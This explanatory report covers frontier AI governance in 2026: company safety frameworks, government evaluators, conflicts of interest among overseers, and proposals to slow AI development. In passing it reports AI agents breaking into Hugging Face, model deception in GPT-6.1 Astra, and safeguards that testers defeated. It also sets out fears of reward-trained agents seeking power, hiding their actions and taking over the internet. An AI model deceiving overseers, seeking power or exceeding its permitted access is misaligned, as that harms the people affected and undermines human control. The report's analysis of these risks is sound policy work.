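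European law has changed which dangers OpenAI assesses, at least in its written policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the EU code requires signatories to consider. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track either one separately. Loss of control includes deception by a model, one of the problems reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. However, OpenAI describes its risk levels for manipulation, and most of those for loss of control, as "exploratory". The Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers released models and applies to internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get around human oversight.

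Critics can hold a company to a public document of this kind. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken California's law when it released Astra. The group argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI could reply that its framework promises only "details of these assessments" in a system card or other report, and that California accepts system cards. Whether the allegation is right depends on whether Astra's system card summarised every assessment that the framework required. Only Bonta can ask a court to penalise a violation.

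Officials who enforce the law do not have to follow OpenAI's division of responsibility. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with California's AI statute, but Bonta's suit under the state's older laws names the Foundation and OpenAI Group, whose boards are responsible for supervising the executives.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within what is now its science and technology department. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it kept its research on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The United States renamed its own institute four months later.

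Companies give the institute access voluntarily, often before release, and can withdraw it. Its testers look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat a model's safeguards. Its alignment tests also appear in Astra's system card. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. A developer can use such a finding to strengthen a model before launch, but the institute, like CAISI, cannot require a fix or delay a release.

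In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not yet passed a law imposing them. The delay is a problem because the institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Making access compulsory would remove that worry, but companies might then share less than they do now, and it is hard for a law to make engineers willing to explain how a model works.

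### Who approves a model in China?

In China, a company must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion. In practice this covers almost every general chatbot. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, the company assesses the security of its own service and applies to the regulator's provincial office, which may test the model before passing the case to the national office. Officials can refuse registration and can later order a service to suspend. Much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content. Under the technical standard that the regulator's reviewers have used, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought not to answer. A model that passes this test could still be dangerously good at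 hacking. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a model and let its own staff use it before applying for registration.

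## What happens when the same people move between companies, oversight bodies and government?

Few people know how to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, so companies, oversight bodies and governments often hire the same people. This spreads their knowledge, but an overseer who may later want a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. US federal officials must follow conflict-of-interest law, although the White House can waive part of it. The rules for Anthropic's trustees and for outside evaluators are looser. They did not stop a trustee from becoming an Anthropic executive, or an evaluator from discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.

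### Paul Christiano's route back to OpenAI

Christiano has worked for two frontier developers' oversight bodies, a testing nonprofit's parent organisation and the US government.

| Dates | Post | Influence on safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Head of alignment research at OpenAI | Developed training methods |
| From 2021 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit | Independent research |
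| 2023–2024 | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Could help choose Anthropic's directors |
| From April 2024 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, later a senior adviser at CAISI | Designed and ran government tests |
| From September 2026 | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and member of its SSC | Can help the committee delay a release |

At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust when he joined the government. Axios (2024) reported his appointment on April 16.

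These posts have left Christiano with ties to other organisations in the field. METR began as part of his own organisation, ARC, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). It now assesses OpenAI's models, so he may have to weigh its findings. He also once lived with Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival. None of this is improper, and anyone with his experience would probably have similar ties.

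Press reports disagreed about whether he had left the government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his CAISI job in the past tense. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him, described him as a current adviser there and promised that in that role he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The Foundation's account, which describes his position in September, is more convincing because the promise would be pointless if he had already left.

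The recusal reduces the conflict of interest. It sensibly covers rivals' models too, since a damaging finding about one of them could help OpenAI. But it also means CAISI, which had just lost another director, can no longer use one of its most experienced testers for testing. The promise covers only his government work, and the announcement mentions no similar step at OpenAI, for instance if the SSC had to discuss a critical report from CAISI.

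### Why did he join?

In his statement of September 9, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. Taken literally, these figures imply that he expects the risk to grow, to nearly 6 per cent in each of the second and third years. He called them subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

He thinks AI research could be fully automated in anything from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Within six months, they might make more progress in algorithms than people have made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.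 He thinks recent incidents suggest that this is more than theoretical.

Christiano believes controlling this risk will take national and international coordination. But he thinks a single developer can do a lot by itself, including slowing down when necessary. He joined OpenAI because it could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which will make it harder for OpenAI to use his name as reassurance.

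### Liddell and Cuéllar at Anthropic

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on February 13, 2026. He had been deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and had worked on several presidential transition teams, according to Anthropic (2026). Before that he was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors.

Financial News listed Liddell's appointment among several that have led people to suspect AI companies of hiring former officials to influence policy. Two weeks after he joined Anthropic, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, so if Anthropic wanted protection from the administration, it did not get it in time. Liddell also appears to hold a seat that the Trust fills, so the executives he supervises probably did not choose him. His contacts could still help the company in later disputes.

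Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to the company itself raises a harder problem. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, led the state's working group on frontier models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and the group's report helped shape Senate Bill 53. He became a trustee on January 21, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said then that he planned to return to Stanford University in July, so he probably did not join the Trust as a step towards a job at the company. But Kahn reported that he left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

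The rule against financial stakes did not stop Cuéllar from moving directly from trustee to a management role at Anthropic. Vas Narasimhan and Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, both became directors while he was a trustee, so he probably had a say in choosing people who now supervise him and his colleagues.

There is no sign that Cuéllar favoured Anthropic while serving as a trustee. But the remaining trustees now know that they could realistically get a senior job there, and a trustee who wanted one might hesitate to remove a director or oppose a release. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would remove most of that temptation.

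### David Sacks's ethics waivers

Federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests, or those of any organisation where they are a director or are negotiating for a job. This probably explains Christiano's recusal. The White House can waive the rule for an official if it decides that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work.

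Sacks, a venture capitalist, received such waivers while he advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington cleared him to work on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", The Lever reported. This covers rules for the whole industry, but not a dispute between the government and one cryptocurrency exchange. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*).

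He also received a waiver for AI. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers".

Some waivers may be justified, because people who know an industry well often own part of it, and shares in private start-ups can be hard to sell quickly. But Sacks had hundreds of investments, and it is hard to see how the White House could conclude that his conflict was minor. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee pointed out that his financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside the government could verify the facts in his crypto waiver.

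As a special government employee, Sacks also had to stay within the 130-day limit. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a day counts towards the limit if the adviser is paid for it or does more than trivial work. Such advisers follow looser ethics rules because their work is supposed to be temporary, and a private employer may pay them for time spent on government business.

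Someone working five days a week would reach the limit in 26 weeks. On September 17, 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress opened an inquiry into whether Sacks had exceeded it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). Sacks stayed until March 2026.

### What do cooling-off rules cover?

Federal cooling-off rules restrict how former officials deal with the government but do not stop them from working for a company. Former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Former senior officials also may not lobby their old department for at least a year. They can usually advise a new employer behind the scenes from their first day.

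Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, became an adviser to OpenAI in November 2026. His duties include helping its teams understand what national security institutions need. He can do that immediately, but he cannot lobby the Army for OpenAI until a year after he left office.

Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July. The permanent ban applies to matters between particular parties, so it would not cover a broad national plan. In Britain, Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of a government research agency on September 7 and joined Anthropic, which former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak advises. These cases attracted attention because the people were prominent, so they do not show how common such moves are.

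Federal conflict-of-interest rules cover government work, so they do not apply to Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management or to Christiano's earlier ties to Anthropic. They do not normally apply to private evaluators either.

### Evaluators' conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers evaluators who "simultaneously work" for the company they are testing or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

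One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic had job talks with the company, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covered the talks, which METR disclosed elsewhere. A federal official in the same position would have had to stop working on matters that affected Anthropic's finances.

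Bak-Coleman also found that Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his previous job at OpenAI.

Scientific journals have stricter disclosure rules. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. A similar rule for AI oversight would have required Cunningham to disclose his time at OpenAI and Christiano to disclose his seat on Anthropic's trust, which he left about 29 months before joining the SSC. It would not have covered Christiano's earlier job at OpenAI or Liddell's job in the White House.

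Ties to a competitor can also matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from the work. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They let a panel member with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

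Over 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated September 18, 2026. It called for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and to have no significant commercial business with frontier developers beyond the evaluation. It also called for frontier developers not to own or govern evaluators.

OpenAI has protocols for its embedded assessors that cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI can also screen the evaluator's staff for conflicts of interest. OpenAI therefore helps decide who is independent enough to assess it. It has good reason to look for ties to Anthropic, but less reason to object to an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI.

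Some evaluators also depend on money from people who work in the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the organisation received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. These donors have no editorial control, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. But Transluce would be in serious difficulty if the donors stopped giving, and most of them work for a competitor of the company it is now assessing.

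*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Both organisations are assessing OpenAI, so their agreement on a finding would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

### Shared expertise or dependence?

The benefits of movement are clearest in Christiano's case. Someone who has run government tests should know how a model can look safer than it is. A part-time director relying on managers' briefings could miss this. A ban on people with industry ties would waste this kind of knowledge. The Commerce Department may have lost some of it when it replaced Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director of CAISI. According to Mitchell, Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office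 of Science, so he knew government science but did not come from a frontier developer.

Even without proof of bias, these ties can damage public trust. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that one of Biden's senior technology advisers had hired staff who later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the investor influenced policy, because people who worry about AI's risks often want similar rules whoever pays them. But a voter who distrusts Anthropic could reasonably wonder whose interests the staff were serving.

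The danger is greatest when an overseer's next job, donation or invitation could come from the company they oversee. Cuéllar's move and METR's job talks fit that description better than Liddell's appointment does. Disclosing recent jobs and pending offers would do very little harm, since it need not exclude anyone. Long waiting periods would do more harm in the case of evaluators, because former employees who had to wait four years before assessing their old company would by then know far less about its current methods. The delay would matter less for trustees, because their main task is to choose good directors, and few of them need to have worked at a frontier developer to do that.

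## Should companies keep the final say?

Executives at the two leading frontier developers accept that they should not decide alone. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". People disagree much more about who should decide instead. Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block training. Sam Altman has proposed shared limits for all developers, without specifying who would enforce them. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, would leave safety to the companies and let courts make them pay for any harm.

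The case for giving someone outside the companies a veto is strong, but it is harder to argue that any existing body is ready to hold one.

| Proposal | Who would decide | On what evidence | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | Not settled; signatories want the US government's help | Not specified | None yet |
| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Government or licensed testers | Risk assessments, tests, reports from embedded evaluators | Block training or release |
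| OpenAI's shared limits (November 2026) | Developers jointly | Perplexity scores and proof of safeguards | Not specified |
| Sacks's alternative (September 2026) | Companies, then courts after any harm | Evidence in a lawsuit | Damages |

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published *Pacing the Frontier*. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms, and Amodei was among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day the number had passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

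The open letter from frontier lab employees came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter too. The main reason to start early, Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. For example, nobody can confirm that a rival has stopped a training run unless someone has already worked out how to check.

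Many of the signatories own shares in their employers, so they had more to lose than most people who call for a slowdown. But the letter left open who would use the tools and when, which made it easier for executives to sign.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's proposals became more specific in 2026. In June he called for compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for a slower pace because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

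His essay of November 30 set out five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- A developer would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
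- Outside evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment if safety and security had not kept up.

Giving an outside body the power to block training would be the biggest change. CAISI and METR can currently only report what they find, and even the European Commission's powers mainly cover models on the market.

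The plan might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had seen warning signs at least ten days beforehand, and an evaluator reading the same records could have alerted a tester with the power to order a halt. This would have worked only if the law covered tests as well as training, and if the evaluator had judged the evidence better than OpenAI's staff did.

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone and attributed the gap to investor pressure. Amodei said the company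 might extend the 14-day period.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because the previous model could keep doing research during each wait.

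The line between safety work and capability work is also hard to enforce. A model that finds errors in the training software makes that software more secure and probably makes the next training run more efficient.

### OpenAI's shared limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI calculates it between pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and later stages such as reinforcement learning. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, which it calls the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76.

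Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman backed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would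 happen to a company that broke the rules.

The scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per fragment. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 7. If the first splits the line into seven fragments and the second into ten, their losses per fragment are 1.0 and 0.7. The second then appears to be at Pachocki's danger level, while the first appears far from it. Each company also tests its models on its own private code.

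An outside body could solve both problems fairly simply by keeping one secret set of texts, running every company's models on it and calculating the loss per character. Companies would have to give the body access to models straight after pretraining, which is much more access than they give most evaluators now.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a more serious objection on December 4. If developers capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought could be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from later training, so a limit on perplexity would have applied equally to both models. Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements", and his proposal would not work without them.

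### Why not slow down voluntarily?

In September, Sacks answered Anthropic and OpenAI by telling them to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Within hours of Amodei's call for a slower pace, executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all welcomed it. If the companies all agree, it is reasonable to ask why they need a law.

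The usual reply is that companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do. On this view, only an outside authority that binds every company can produce the slowdown they all want.

But mistrust may be all that keeps the executives from slowing down. If each would slow down as long as the others did, reliable information might be enough. Embedded evaluators could confirm that every company had stopped a particular kind of training, and nobody would need the power to force them. If some executives would break the agreement as soon as they saw an advantage, evaluators would only reveal the cheating, and somebody would need the power to stop it. A law that included both inspection and a veto would cover either case.

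Competition law is another obstacle, and one that companies can't remove themselves. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, probably because rivals that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law.

Companies have recently shown that they can slow down alone for weeks. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September at what it called "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. No frontier developer has stopped alone for a year, so the argument that companies lose ground by holding back is stronger for longer pauses.

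### The public's share of the risk

Even a company without competitors might take too much risk, because its owners don't bear all of the losses. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that causes $2 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most a quarter of that, and the rest falls on other people, who had no vote on the release.

Sacks's preferred remedy, product liability, makes companies pay for the harm they cause. It needs no new agency, and it gives executives a reason to look for dangers that regulators have not thought of. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and damages cannot reverse deaths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own. Amodei agrees and wants regulation as well, with no protection from lawsuits for companies that have merely complied with the rules.

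Delay also harms people outside the companies. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A regulator who blocks a model that would have helped to find a cure harms patients who will never know about it, and agencies tend to get more blame for accidents than for missed discoveries. This is a good reason to make regulators consider benefits and publish their reasons, but it does not show that the company selling the model should weigh the risks and benefits by itself.

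### Do governments have the expertise and speed?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. The federal government's record supports the comparison. CAISI is short of money and keeps losing its directors, while OpenAI and Anthropic can pay far more for the same specialists.

A regulator without enough experts may also rely on the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After investigating, the House Transportation Committee (2020) criticised both the company's conflicts of interest and the agency's oversight. Government approval can therefore offer little assurance of safety if the government lacks experts who can question the company's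 experts.

The government could partly overcome its lack of expertise and the slowness of legislation. Licensed private testers could supply much of the knowledge, and banking supervisors already work inside banks that pay better than the government does. Congress could also pass one law that grants the power to block models and lets an agency update the technical thresholds, so that a new statute wouldn't be needed each time models improved.

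Speed matters more for stopping a model than for approving one. An order to stop a dangerous training run may have to arrive within hours, but most releases can wait a few weeks for a decision. Delaying a release still does harm, especially if the model helps hospitals and banks find security flaws before criminals do. Companies can also be slow. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

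Lack of expertise is the best argument against handing the decision to a government agency now. It is a weaker argument against ever doing so, because governments have built similar expertise in aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people who can defeat a frontier model's safeguards.

### Is regulation a way to exclude rivals?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies write rules that protect them from competition. Safety audits cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so the small company spends a greater share of its income on them. Limits on capability could also preserve the current ranking, because a challenger could catch up with the leaders but never overtake them.

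Amodei and OpenAI would both apply the rules only to the most advanced companies, and Lehane explicitly excludes start-ups and small developers. That addresses the concern about small firms fairly well. It helps a well-funded newcomer less, because the full set of rules would start to apply just as it became a serious competitor.

Other parts of Amodei's plan do not look like a bid for protection. He would keep companies liable for harm and let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for one weak federal law that overrode all other rules. Anthropic has become less sympathetic to overriding state laws since June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a "surgical" override for the safety functions that a federal law covered.

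People who want much stronger regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. He argues that the industry should not police itself. Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei, but Sacks opposes an approval system, while Karpf wants people other than Amodei to set the pace.

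Sacks also doubts that the danger justifies new powers. He said in September that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Regulatory capture is a risk in any industry, but the usual protections are to draft rules in public, have independent experts write them, and limit officials from taking jobs with the companies they regulate. Leaving the companies in charge gives them even more influence over their own rules.

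### Too much power for one government?

A government that could block any training run would have great power over a technology that matters to its economy, armed forces and elections. People who fear this can point to the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the government letter that led to a worldwide shutdown of models.

The power to refuse approval for a model is safer than the power to give its developer orders, but officials can use refusal to pressure the developer into doing what they want. For example, they could delay approval until the developer agreed to let the police use the model for mass surveillance. The developer might give in without any written order for a court to review.

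OpenAI argues that commercial competition helps to prevent power from concentrating, which is true as long as several companies remain close competitors. It also argues that a public framework would reduce the concentration of power, because a few private laboratories would no longer set the rules. These arguments can both be right, and whether a law spreads or concentrates power depends on who appoints the regulator, whether a president can dismiss the regulator at will, how quickly a company can appeal, and whether safety is the only permitted ground for refusal.

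Dividing the authority would also help. Amodei's version leaves states free to go further and lets licensed third parties do the testing, so a White House that wanted to punish or excuse a company would not control every decision. This division would cause more delay, and regulators might disagree. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a power this large, because the president already has considerable informal influence over developers, with few of these protections.

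### The statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if others did not. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, along with people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

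The charge that Anthropic is racing is largely accurate, and Amodei nearly concedes it. He wrote that his "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to copy them, works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

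Anthropic's position is therefore that it will take small steps alone and larger ones only with others. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, and said Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security. These steps require some sacrifice and go further than the signatories might have expected. But Amodei described them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can end them when it likes.

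The statement does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. Direct comparisons of the companies have mostly ranked it first, though with poor marks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts gave Anthropic an A− for governance and accountability. OpenAI and xAI got C−, Google DeepMind D and Meta D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control the most extreme risks.

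SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35 per cent that month, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. All these grades predate Anthropic's February change and both companies' new rules for training, and they rest mainly on public documents. A company earns a good governance grade for having a trust, a committee or a complaints procedure, but the grade is weaker evidence of whether any of them would stop a profitable release.

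### Separating builders from approvers

Other industries have learned to separate the people who build something from the people who approve it. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority with the sole power to grant exceptions to technical requirements. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. At most frontier developers, by contrast, the executives who accept a model's remaining risk also answer for its launch.

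The separation that Campos and colleagues recommend for AI is milder, because the managers, directors and auditors would all still work for the company or at its invitation.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors regularly reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

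The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody can measure the true probability that a model will escape control, whereas a second auditor can measure the same chimney. Auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator with the power to punish. Still, the experiment suggests that letting a company choose and pay its evaluator can distort the findings, even when the evaluator is nominally independent. Anthropic's June framework would keep this arrangement by having each developer hire its own evaluator. An agency could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers.

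Separation also has drawbacks. People who had no part in building a model know less about it, and a reviewer with no stake in the launch has little reason to care about the benefits of releasing it. NASA's proposed authority would have dealt with this by employing engineers rather than leaving the decision to administrators.

### Where the sides disagree about facts

Evidence could settle much of this dispute. Amodei believes careful work can make the risks very small, while Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Häggström compares developers to people driving in thick fog near a canyon, who need to stop the car. Amodei accepts that he should stop if safe development proves impossible, so he and Häggström disagree mainly about how dangerous the next few generations of models are.

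Nobody knows how long an American slowdown could last before Chinese developers caught up, though Amodei puts the usual lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. It is also unclear whether a public agency could match the companies' expertise within a few years, but published trials of embedded evaluators and a better-funded CAISI would provide some evidence fairly soon.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts. Suppose everyone agreed that a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and a good chance of curing several cancers. A patient with one of those cancers might accept a risk that a healthy parent would refuse. People also differ over whether they most fear an American government, a private company or a foreign dictatorship having too much power. A company's engineers may know better than anyone how likely the catastrophe is, but that does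 not give its executives a special claim to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.
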